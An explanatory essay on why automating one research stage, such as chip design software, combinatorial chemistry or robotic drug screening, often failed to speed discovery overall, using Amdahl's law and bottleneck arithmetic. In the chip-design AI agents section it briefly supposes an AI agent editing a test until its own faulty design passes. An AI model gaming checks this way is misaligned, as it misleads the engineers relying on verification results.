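# When automating one stage of research did not speed up discovery: drug screening, genome sequencing, chip design and the lessons for AI research

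## How speeding up one stage of research can leave the whole as slow as before

Several times since the 1970s, engineers and scientists have made one step of research far cheaper or faster without the final product arriving any sooner. These steps include designing chips, making and testing chemical compounds, reading genomes and working out the shapes of proteins. This history is relevant now because AI systems do a growing share of research, including research on AI itself, and people disagree about how much this will speed up research as a whole.

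Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote an estimate that new methods in drug discovery let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s as at the start of the 1980s. Yet the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending kept falling, halving about every nine years from 1950 to 2010.

### Stages, bottlenecks and three meanings of "faster"

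A stage is one step of a research process whose output the next step needs. For example, chemists make a compound, then biologists test it. The throughput of a stage is the number of items it can process in a given time, which is different from how long one item takes. A container ship takes weeks to cross an ocean but delivers thousands of containers when it arrives. The bottleneck is the stage that limits the output or speed of the whole process at a given time. Relieving one bottleneck makes another stage the bottleneck.

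"Faster discovery" can mean any of these:

- less time per discovery, from first idea to finished product
- more discoveries a year
- a lower cost per discovery, with the failures counted in

The number of drugs produced each year, the time each one takes and the cost of each can change independently. A company that runs twice as many identical projects side by side gets twice as many drugs a year, but no drug arrives sooner and each costs the same as before. A company that pays extra to rush a project gets the drug earlier at a higher price. The fall in drugs per dollar concerns only cost. The number of drugs reaching the market each year can hold steady during such a fall if companies keep spending more.

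### Amdahl's law

The basic rule for how much time a faster stage can save comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl disputed the idea that progress depended on linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and that work apparently had to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved it, the remaining 20% would limit the machine to about five times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors shared the other work. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

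The 1967 paper makes the argument in words. The usual formula for it is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). Speeding up a part that took half the total time can therefore at most double the speed of the whole.

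A hypothetical research project has four stages that take 10, 20, 30 and 40 weeks, or 100 weeks in all. Someone automates the 10-week stage and makes it 100 times faster, so p, the stage's share of the original time, is 0.1 and s, the stage's speedup, is 100. The stage now takes a tenth of a week and the project takes 90.1 weeks, so the overall speedup is 1/0.901, or about 1.11.

| Change to the pipeline | Weeks per project | Speedup |
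|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10-week stage 100 times faster | 90.1 | 1.11 |
| 40-week stage twice as fast | 80 | 1.25 |
| First three stages all 100 times faster | 40.6 | 2.46 |

If the longest of a project's four stages takes 40% of the total time, doubling the speed of that stage saves more time than making the shortest stage a hundred times faster. Automating the other three stages almost completely would still leave the project taking about 40% as long as before.

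The formula covers only the time each project takes. Suppose one team staffs each stage and projects follow one another as on an assembly line. One project then finishes every 40 weeks, because the last team needs 40 weeks for each. Speeding up the 10-week stage does not change that rate. Hiring a second team for the last stage would raise output to one project every 30 weeks, with the 30-week stage as the new bottleneck, but each project would still take 100 weeks.

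In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes on things like waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant, recruiting patients, breeding mice to the right genotype and getting ethics approval. The 5% is an assumption made for the example, and the conclusion depends on it. If reading and forming hypotheses took up 50% of the project, the same tool would nearly halve the project's length.

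There are two other reasons to be careful when applying the formula to research. First, it holds the amount of work fixed, but a laboratory with a faster tool will usually do more work, such as making more compounds or testing ideas that were previously too expensive. Second, it treats the stages as independent, but the quality of an early stage can affect how long a later one takes. A better early stage might shorten a later one, for instance by supplying a drug whose effect is so large that a small trial can detect it, while a worse one can lengthen it.

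### Four ways to lose a gain

1. The stage took up a small share of the time. This is the case that Amdahl's law describes, and it needs nothing to go wrong. The automation works as promised and the project still takes 90.1 weeks.

2. Items queue at the next stage. Say a laboratory sends ten drug candidates a year to a clinic that can test ten. The laboratory automates and sends a hundred. The clinic still tests ten, and the queue grows by ninety a year. Pink Sheet's *Pharma's R&D Fix*, a trade-press report, has a real complaint of this sort from Steven Paul, then head of the research laboratories at the drug company Lilly, about pipelines "overloaded" with candidates for the middle round of human trials. A queue need not waste the whole gain, since the clinic can pick the best ten of the hundred. That helps only if somebody can tell which ten are best.

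3. The faster stage passes on worse candidates. Twice the candidates at half the pass rate gives the same output:
   - Before: 10 candidates × 10% pass rate = 1 drug
   - After: 20 candidates × 5% pass rate = 1 drug

The company is worse off, because it now pays to test 20 candidates for its one drug. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of such choices. Its key variable is predictive validity, meaning how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that the real outcome would give. When good candidates are rare, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between test and outcome can cancel a tenfold gain in the number of candidates tested.

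4. The goal itself gets harder. A new drug has to compete with the drugs already on sale, and the better those are, the fewer candidates can beat them. Governments raise the bar too. As Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, recount, a 1962 US law began to require proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe. A tool that is twice as good, aimed at a problem that has become twice as hard, yields what the old tool yielded.

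Several of these can happen at once. A queue shows up as a backlog, but worse candidates and harder goals are difficult to tell apart because both show up as failures at later stages.

In drug trials, for example, Filipova and colleagues gathered published failure rates going back to the 1960s and found that about 80 to 91% of the drugs entering human trials never reached the market, with the peak in the 2000s and 2010s. At 80%, a company needs five candidates in trials for each approval, and at 91% it needs eleven. Several of the authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they read the failures as evidence against it, but the rates come from earlier studies by other people. Failures could have peaked because companies were putting weaker candidates into trials, or because they had moved on to harder diseases with candidates as good as ever.

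### What would have happened without the automation

Flat output is weak evidence that a tool did nothing. Suppose a field makes 20 discoveries a year when a new tool arrives and still makes 20 a year a decade later. The tool may have been useless, or the easier problems may have run out, leaving ones twice as hard, so that without the tool the field would now be making only 10.

Scannell and Bosley write that, in drug research, either powerful headwinds outweighed the gains in research tools or many of those gains were illusory. But headwinds can be used to excuse any tool's failure to speed up discovery. Someone who says that automation prevented a decline needs separate evidence that a decline was coming, such as stricter approval rules or better existing treatments, and a rough estimate of its size.

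One can estimate a tool's effect by comparing companies that adopted it early with companies that adopted it late, or diseases it suited with diseases it did not. Both comparisons can mislead, because early adopters may have been richer or better run to begin with, and the tool may suit exactly the diseases that were easier anyway. Another approach is to trace each successful drug back to the method that found it. This gives a count of the drugs found with the tool, but it overstates the tool's effect wherever an older method would have found the same drug a little later.

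### From target to approved drug

Drug development starts with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers pick a target that genetic or biochemical evidence links to a disease. They then have to validate it. The 2025 review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains that this means confirming both that the molecule plays a part in the disease and that changing its activity will help. Building the case for a target may take many years, according to *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011).

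The next stage is the search for a hit, a compound that shows activity against the target. One common method is high-throughput screening, in which robots test very many compounds. Hits are poor drugs because, according to the 2023 review *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, they usually work only at micromolar concentrations and tend to act on other molecules as well. Chemists modify a hit until it becomes a lead, which is more selective and typically works at nanomolar concentrations (one nanomolar is a thousandth of a micromolar). They then adjust the lead through repeated rounds of designing, making and testing, so that it dissolves, reaches the right tissue and does not poison the patient.

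The best compound then goes through nonclinical testing, including safety tests in animals. Before giving it to people, a US developer must send the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can put the trial on hold.

Human trials run in phases, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, sets out what each is for:

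- Phase I tests mainly safety and dosage, in 20 to 100 people, over several months.
- Phase II gives the first evidence of benefit and more data on side effects. It takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. These trials are too small to settle whether the drug works.
- Phase III is the attempt to settle it, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Longer and larger trials also bring out rare side effects.
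- Phase IV follows patients for safety after approval.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage takes and how many candidates survive it, using trial contracts, FDA records and published success rates, mostly from 2000 to 2018. Because the stages overlap, the times below run from the start of one stage to the start of the next. The last column follows 100 candidates from the start of nonclinical testing.

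| Stage | Patients per trial | Months until next stage starts | Share that move on | Candidates entering, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | none | 31.2 | 68% | 100 |
| Phase I | 51 | 16.6 | 60.2% | 68 |
| Phase II | 235 | 27.2 | 35.9% | 41 |
| Phase III | 630 | 25.9 | 65.5% | 15 |
| FDA review | none | 16.2 (to approval) | 88.3% | 10 |

Between eight and nine of the 100 win approval, and the process takes 117 months, almost ten years. Hughes and colleagues give 12 to 15 years for the whole path from first idea to launch. That leaves roughly two to five years before nonclinical testing for choosing the target, finding hits and improving leads. This estimate is crude because the two papers rest on different data, but it is good enough to apply Amdahl's law. If that early work took no time, a new drug would arrive between 1.2 and 1.5 times as fast.

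Early-stage automation looks somewhat more promising for reducing cost. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the direct spending on one successful drug at $173 million. The total rises to $516 million with the cost of failures included, and to $879 million with the cost of tying up money for years. The nonclinical stage makes up 7% of the first figure and 40% of the last, because companies pay for it earliest and for the most candidates. The 40% is uncertain because the researchers had no direct data on nonclinical spending and inferred it from a ratio in an older study. If it is correct, free nonclinical testing would cut the full cost of a drug by two fifths.

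Most candidates that reach Phase II drop out there. Doubling the Phase II pass rate to 72% would double the number of approvals, to 17 per 100 candidates, if the additional candidates that passed did as well afterwards as the others. Doubling the number of candidates at the start would also give 17 approvals, but the industry would have to put another 100 compounds through nonclinical testing, 68 through Phase I and 41 through Phase II.

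Because drug development takes so long, it also takes years to judge a new tool. A screening method that came into use in 1995 could hardly have affected the number of approvals before about 2005, so nobody could tell from a flat count in the years between whether the method worked.

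## Chip design software and the limits that remained, 1970–2026

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that simulates, synthesises, lays out and checks chip designs. ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's joint technology forecast, estimates that a chip designer in 2001 completed about 23 times as much circuitry in a year as one in 1990. A new chip still took about a year to design. Companies had used the gain to design larger chips, and the work of checking a chip can grow much faster than the chip does.

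Unlike the number of new drugs per dollar, the number of transistors on a chip grew quickly throughout this period, doubling about every two years. The design software clearly did not fail, but it is harder to say how much it sped up progress and how much it only kept progress from slowing down.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip project goes through roughly these stages, which overlap and often loop back:

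1. Engineers write a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power.
2. They turn it into code that describes which values the chip stores and how those values change at each tick of its clock. Engineers call this register-transfer-level (RTL) code.
3. They verify the design, meaning that they check before manufacture that it does what the specification says.
4. Synthesis software converts the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
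5. Engineers and software decide where each gate sits and where each wire runs.
6. The company sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which work like photographic negatives, and uses them to print the chip onto silicon layer by layer.
7. Engineers test the first chips. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing, a respin.

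*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper on an AI design system from the company Verkor, estimates that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. The paper describes late changes as the most painful part of the work. A bug found just before tape-out forces engineers to undo part of a finished layout, and the fix may introduce more bugs.

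### What the software automated

Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had just over 2,000 transistors, few enough for engineers to draw by hand. By 2012 an Intel server processor had more than 3 billion, according to *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020).

Circuit simulation came first. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley released SPICE, a program that calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit from mathematical models of its components. Until then, engineers often tested a circuit by wiring separate components together on a board, but these behave differently from the same components packed together on silicon.

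Chip designers also needed to know a particular factory's process in detail. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) addressed this with design rules that gave the minimum widths and spacings of the shapes on a chip as multiples of a single length. A designer who followed the rules could send a layout to a factory and expect it to be manufacturable. In Spencer and Seitz's *Engines of Progress* (1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz compares the factory to a photographic printer, who uses the same paper whatever the picture shows.

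Placement and routing software took over much of the drawing. Seitz showed his audience a one-page plot of an area a quarter of a millimetre across and said that a whole chip of the time would fill 6,400 such pages.

In the 1980s engineers also began to describe circuits in hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL, and synthesis software chose the gates. One line of code that multiplies two numbers can turn into thousands of gates. The ITRS chapter dates this way of working to 1990 and uses that year as the baseline for its estimates of designer productivity, which come from the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest:

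| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL code and synthesis | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who work across several design steps | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Linked tools from RTL code to layout | 91,000 |

The largest jump in productivity came when engineers reused existing blocks, such as memory controllers, in new chips. The two reuse steps together multiplied productivity by about six, and the other three steps after 1990 multiplied it by a little under four. Much of the measured gain came from skipping design work, although reuse does depend on automation, since synthesis software can fit an old block's code to a new factory process.

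Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a radio antenna or a sensor, remained hard to design automatically. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) reports that experts still designed most of them by hand, with little more than a SPICE-like simulator and a drawing program. On chips that combine analog and digital circuits, the analog part usually takes up little of the area, but it was often the bottleneck in design and the cause of expensive extra manufacturing runs.

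### The design productivity gap

In the mid-1990s the industry feared that designers would soon be unable to use all the transistors that factories could make. William Spencer, head of the industry's research consortium Sematech, reported a consensus among design experts that chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the number of designers needed for a leading chip would grow by a third every year, or about 18-fold in a decade.

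Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives different figures for Sematech's warning, with annual growth of 40% in manufacturing capability and 20% in design. At those rates, the industry would need a little less than five times as many designers each decade, so the size of the predicted crisis depended heavily on how one measured chip growth.

Harry Foster, who has long worked on the industry's main survey of chip verification, argues that the industry never felt the gap. Reuse is probably much of the reason, given how much it contributed in the ITRS estimates. Companies also hired more people. In Wallstreetcn's article on an AI-designed chip, *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, Sunil Shenoy, a former senior vice president of engineering at Intel, recalls that forty years ago one or two engineers could design a chip. Krishna and colleagues write that today's leading-edge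 teams number in the hundreds. Companies still produced larger chips, but the gap does seem to have made each one more expensive to design. In 2001 the ITRS chapter called design costs the greatest threat to the whole roadmap.

The ITRS targets show that the industry's planners expected nearly all of the gain from better tools to go into bigger designs rather than into finishing the same chips sooner. The targets called for productivity to rise from 1.2 million transistors per designer per year in 2001 to 117 million in 2016, about 98 times as much. Over the same years, the time to design a new system-on-chip (a chip that combines a processor with most of the other circuits a device needs) was to fall from 12 months to 9. The industry set these targets in advance, so they don't measure what companies achieved.

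A chip's value to customers also grew more slowly than its transistor count. The ITRS chapter cites a rule of thumb from consumer electronics that a product's usefulness grows linearly while its number of transistors grows exponentially.

### Why verification became the largest task

A chip stores information in elements that each hold a 0 or a 1. One element has two possible states, two have four, and n have 2ⁿ. Suppose an engineer wants to check every possible state of a small block and has a simulator that gets through a million states a second:

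| Storage elements | Possible states | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 80 | about 1.2 trillion trillion | 38 billion years |

Doubling the number of storage elements in a chip squares the number of possible states, so faster tools barely help. A simulator a thousand times as fast could check a chip with only ten more storage elements in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

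The ITRS chapter uses the same reasoning, and adds that the number of transistors was itself growing exponentially. It also says verification became the bottleneck because the industry had put more effort into automating synthesis, layout and the generation of manufacturing tests, and those tools had succeeded. On the most complex projects, verification engineers already outnumbered designers by two or three to one.

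The exponential growth in states is a worst case, because many states can never occur. Engineers also don't try to check every state. They simulate a selection of situations, test blocks separately before combining them, and for some properties use formal verification, which proves a statement about every state without checking each one individually. The ITRS chapter warned that without major breakthroughs verification would become a "show-stopping barrier" to the industry's progress. Chips kept growing for another two decades, so either the breakthroughs came or the warning was too strong.

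Krishna and colleagues describe an example of the errors engineers look for. Their AI system had designed a small processor, and a test program made it jump ahead to a later instruction. The processor had already fetched the next instruction in line and should have discarded it, but it carried out that instruction and wrote a wrong value into one of its registers. The AI system caught the error because it compared each value the processor wrote with the output of a trusted simulator. For a new kind of chip, engineers may have to write the simulator themselves, and if they misread the specification, they can put the same mistake into both the design and the test.

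Reusing a circuit block saves less work on verification than on design. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a proof that a block works in one configuration does not automatically carry over to its other configurations. Engineers also have to check how the block behaves alongside the other blocks in the new design.

Estimates of verification's share of the work vary with what people count:

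- about half of project time in the 2026 edition of the industry survey, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026)
- over 60% of the design cycle in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a review of AI agents in chip design
- nearly half of the working time of designers, people whose main job is something else, in *UCAgent* (2026)

If verification takes half of a project's time, then under Amdahl's law the project would finish at most twice as fast even if everything else became instantaneous.

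### Failed first chips, masks and factory time

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production without a respin. Figures for the success rate usually come from a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification software. For most of the past 20 years, the rate stayed within a fairly stable range while chips grew. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, from the Siemens-linked training site Verification Academy, takes this as a sign that verification was keeping up.

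The share of chip projects that succeeded with their first silicon fell to about 14% in 2024, then the lowest figure in more than two decades of surveys. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports 5% for 2026. Most projects also run late (75% in the 2024 survey, as quoted by Wang).

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- The survey changed how it found participants in 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating figures from before and after the change as measurements of the same population, so part of the drop to 14% may come from asking different people.
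- The 2026 survey recruited in the same way as the 2024 one, which makes the drop from 14% to 5% easier to trust. But some questions in 2024 had unusually many missing answers, and only 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 worked on this type of chip. Five percent of 320 is 16 people.
- Car makers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in 2024 was especially pronounced among them. Newcomers could pull down the average even if experienced companies did as well as before.

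Foster, who wrote the 2026 announcement, declines to single out one cause. The 2026 respondents work mostly on chips with several kinds of processor, a lot of embedded software, and safety and security requirements. Faults increasingly arise between parts that each passed their own tests. The goal seems to have become harder, but the survey does not rule out that engineers also got worse at catching ordinary bugs.

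A failed first chip is expensive and causes delay because the factory stage has to run again. The ITRS chapter put the cost of a set of masks and the device that connects a chip to test equipment at about $1 million in 2001, and a later ITRS edition puts it in the millions. Krishna and colleagues write that a single tape-out can now cost tens of millions of dollars. Processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association figures cited by Wang. At those rates, a chip that goes through the full factory process three times spends 36 to 60 weeks there, plus the time engineers need to find and fix each fault. Some fixes are quicker because they change only the upper layers of the chip.

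Software has sped up part of the preparation for manufacturing, but wafers still go through the machines at the same speed as before. Wang says that Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the tool vendor Synopsys reported running certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times as fast.

Even so, the factory limits chip projects less than clinical trials limit drug projects. If a chip takes 20 months to design and 4 to make, instant design would make the project six times as fast.

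### What design would have cost without the tools

The best-known case for design software is an ITRS estimate of the cost of designing a hypothetical handheld organiser chip with 3 million logic gates. The design would have cost about $15 million in 2001, but $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993.

The $342 million figure is calculated from designer productivity. At 91,000 gates per designer per year, a chip with 3 million gates takes about 33 designer-years. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates, it takes 750. The estimate multiplies designer-years by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software, so the costs differ by the same factor of almost 23. It assumes that a company without the tools would have built the same chip anyway, but nobody would have spent $342 million on a chip for an organiser. Companies would have built a simpler chip or waited, and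 the ITRS chapter itself concludes that without new tools either costs become prohibitive or chips become less valuable. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much money the tools saved, and better evidence that chips of this size would not have existed without them.

Some people go further and say that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, would have stopped without automation. A rough calculation supports them. At the 1990 rate, which the ITRS chapter gives as 16,000 transistors per designer per year, a chip with 3 billion transistors would take almost 190,000 designer-years. The true figure would be much lower, because much of such a chip is memory, where one small pattern repeats millions of times. But even a tenth of that would be far beyond any company, so factories might have been able to make chips that nobody could design useful logic for.

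Design tools have also made up for some of the slowdown in gains from manufacturing. According to *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, density has no longer doubled as usual with each new manufacturing generation since 2008, partly because of limits on the patterns that designers can lay out. Better optimisation can still get more out of the same transistors. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) mentions one mathematical method that cut the power use of Intel chips by 30%. Each generation of chips also ran the software that designed the next, which people sometimes cite as a precedent for self-improving AI.

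In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how much research went into Moore's law by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, even though the doubling did not get faster.

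Both findings can be true because the ITRS estimate covers only the productivity of chip designers, while Bloom and co-authors count research spending across the companies, including research on manufacturing smaller transistors. Design software does little for much of that work. Spencer noted that Intel's first factory cost less than $5 million in 1970 and expected a new factory in 2000 to cost about $2 billion. Without the software, the number of researchers would presumably have had to grow by even more than 18 times, or the doubling would have slowed.

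The result also depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and co-authors ask how many researchers it takes to keep density growing at a constant percentage. Doubling from 1 billion transistors adds half a million times as many transistors as doubling from 2,000, so someone who counts transistors added per researcher would conclude that research has become enormously more productive. Percentage growth seems closer to what users notice, especially if the rule of thumb that usefulness grows only linearly is right.

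### Google's chip placement and the AI agents

Before software places the individual gates, engineers decide where to put the chip's large blocks, such as its memories. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could do this in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months. The network placed one block at a time and received a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. The team trained it on earlier chips before applying it to a new one. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

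Other researchers disputed the results. A team at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing usually did better. That technique, which dates from the 1980s, tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, who worked at Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and comparisons that readers needed to judge it. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum in 2024. Much of the disagreement arose because Google did not release its chip designs, so outsiders could not repeat the original test.

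The dispute is about the quality of the layouts, and even if Google is entirely right, its method would have only a modest effect on schedules. If placing the blocks took 3 months of a 24-month project and no other work could proceed during that time, doing it instantly would make the project 1.14 times as fast.

AI agents now take on much more of the process. Krishna and colleagues gave their system a 219-word description of a simple processor. Twelve hours later it had produced a checked layout that should run at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the 1.6 GHz they asked for. The processor would be about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The design relied on a kit of manufacturing data that universities made for research. The kit doesn't match any real factory's process, so nobody could have manufactured the layout as it stood. The team chose to automate every step up to the layout because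 of Amdahl's law. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that their next system designed an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for running AI models) in 80 hours.

In August 2026 the company Architect Labs announced that two people had written the specification for an AI accelerator and that its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, so it has avoided the factory stage and the risk of a respin. Wallstreetcn reports that the system can redo and recheck the design within 48 hours of a change to the specification. Work on the whole chip is an exception because it has to wait for the conventional design software to run. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents from the big tool vendors Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens also depend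 on older tools.

Wang lists very large speedups reported by vendors, including a Cadence customer's checking loop that shrank from five weeks to less than a day and Synopsys's claim that validated RTL code can be reached up to 50 times faster. Neither is a measured reduction in the schedule of a whole chip. Wang also works through a hypothetical project, with shares invented for illustration, in which specification and coding take 15% of the time, verification 35%, layout and physical checks 20%, manufacturing 20% and testing of the finished chip 10%. Making the coding stage four times as fast and verification twice as fast, with small gains elsewhere and 3% of extra overhead, speeds up the project by a factor of 1.47. With the same shares, making both coding and verification 50 times as fast, with no change elsewhere, would speed it up by a factor of 1.96. A project with more verification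 and less layout work would gain more.

Wang also expects queues, because an agent can produce more versions of a circuit than the available simulators and engineers can check. The number of accepted changes may even fall as a result. An agent might also edit a test until its own faulty design passes, so somebody else has to control the tests.

The 2026 industry survey was the first to include questions about AI in verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their verification work. First-silicon success was falling as this use spread, so widespread use has not yet produced a visible improvement in the industry's figures. The decline does not show that AI made verification worse, because the chips also changed and many of the projects probably started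 before the current agents existed.

The most encouraging evidence on overall speed comes from Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its engineers had used its models to speed up the chip's development and improve some of its circuits. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the chip reached tape-out in about nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24. That would make the design stage 2 to 2.7 times as fast. If manufacturing takes four months in either case, the first finished chip would arrive after 13 months instead of 22 to 28, making the whole process 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast.

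It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The 18 to 24 months is an industry-wide figure, and a well-funded team working with an experienced partner like Broadcom might have been faster even without AI. A fair test would compare similar chips from similar teams with and without the AI tools, and measure the time until a version is ready for production. One full respin would add at least four months in the factory, bringing the total for a chip like this to 17 months or more.

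## Combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening, 1988–2010

In the 1990s drug companies automated the start of their research, much as chip companies had automated circuit design. Combinatorial chemistry, which systematically combines chemical building blocks into large sets of related compounds, gave them far more molecules to try, and high-throughput screening used robots to test them. Both methods worked as their engineers had promised. Yet Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, could trace only two of the 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between 1981 and September 2019 to a combinatorial library, and they call one of the two a little speculative. Screening has a better record, but its results took more than a decade to appear.

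### How chemists found drugs before 1990

In a typical drug project of the time, a chemist started with a molecule that already did something useful, such as a hormone, a plant extract or a competitor's drug, and changed one part of it. A biologist tested the new version, often in live animals, and the chemist used the result to choose the next change. A project might make and test about 1,000 compounds in five years, or roughly four a week, with several tests on each.

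An animal test checked several properties of a compound at once. If a rat swallowed a compound and its blood pressure fell, the compound must have survived the stomach, entered the blood, reached the right tissue and acted on something there that affects blood pressure. But these tests were slow and used far more of each compound than a test in a dish. They also rarely showed which molecule in the body the compound acted on.

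In the 1980s molecular biologists learned to copy human genes into other cells and so produce large amounts of a single human protein. A company could now choose a target protein, put it in a dish and measure which compounds acted on it. The industry then turned from watching a compound's effect on a disease to looking for compounds that act on a chosen target, as *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) gives a practical argument for this change in the case of infectious diseases. Laboratories can test only a limited number of compounds in animals, so a quick test on the target lets them start with many more and send only the most promising on to animal tests.

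With such quick tests, four new compounds a week were far too few.

### Split-and-pool synthesis

The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka presented a solution at conferences in 1988. Chemists build the molecules on tiny plastic beads, which makes it easy to wash away leftover chemicals after each reaction. With 20 building blocks and three steps, it works like this:

1. Divide the beads into 20 portions and attach a different building block to each portion.
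2. Pool all the beads, mix them and divide them into 20 portions again. Every portion now contains beads with each of the 20 first blocks.
3. Attach a second block, again a different one for each portion. The beads now carry 20 × 20 = 400 different pairs.
4. Pool, mix and divide once more, then attach a third block. There are now 8,000 different compounds.

Any one bead carries many copies of a single compound, because everything on it went through the same reactions. In general, b building blocks and n steps give bⁿ compounds but need only b × n reactions. With 20 blocks:

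| Steps | Reactions | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 60 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 3,200,000 |

A chemist who made the 8,000 three-block compounds one at a time would need 24,000 reactions instead of 60.

However, nobody knows which compound is on which bead. One solution is to leave the last 20 portions unmixed, so that each contains 400 compounds with the same third block. The chemist tests the 20 mixtures and picks the most active one to find the best third block, then repeats the synthesis with that block fixed to find the best second block, and once more to find the first. This takes 60 tests for 8,000 compounds. The method can fail if a mixture is active because it contains many weak compounds and no strong one.

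Some researchers still test mixtures. Fleeman, LaVoi and colleagues (2015) looked for antibiotics in 37 libraries of mixtures, each containing 10,000 to 750,000 compounds. But many companies came to prefer robots that make each compound in its own container, which gives smaller libraries with known contents. The 800-fold rise in compounds per chemist that Scannell and Bosley quote is an estimate for the new methods in general.

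### How a robotic screen works

Screening robots use plastic plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells. A million compounds fill about 2,600 of the 384-well plates. To look for compounds that block an enzyme, a company goes through these steps:

1. Biologists develop an assay, a test in which the working enzyme produces a signal that a machine can read, such as light.
2. A robot puts a droplet of a different compound into each well. It leaves some wells without any compound for comparison.
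3. The robot adds the enzyme and the chemical that the enzyme acts on.
4. A detector measures the light from each well. If a well is much dimmer than the comparison wells, its compound is a hit.
5. Biologists test the hits again, now at several concentrations. They also run the counter-screens and selectivity screens that European Pharmaceutical Review includes in the usual sequence. These remove compounds that only interfere with the light signal or that block many other proteins too.
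6. Chemists make variants of the remaining hits until one is good enough to be a lead.

*The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a large screen of this type, with live bacteria in place of an enzyme. The researchers tested the roughly 1.7 million compounds in the drug company GlaxoSmithKline's collection, and about 4,000 compounds already known to act on bacteria, against *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. They retested the hits, kept those active below one micromolar and tried them on two strains from patients. That left 2,269 compounds in seven classes. They ended up proposing tebipenem, an existing antibiotic.

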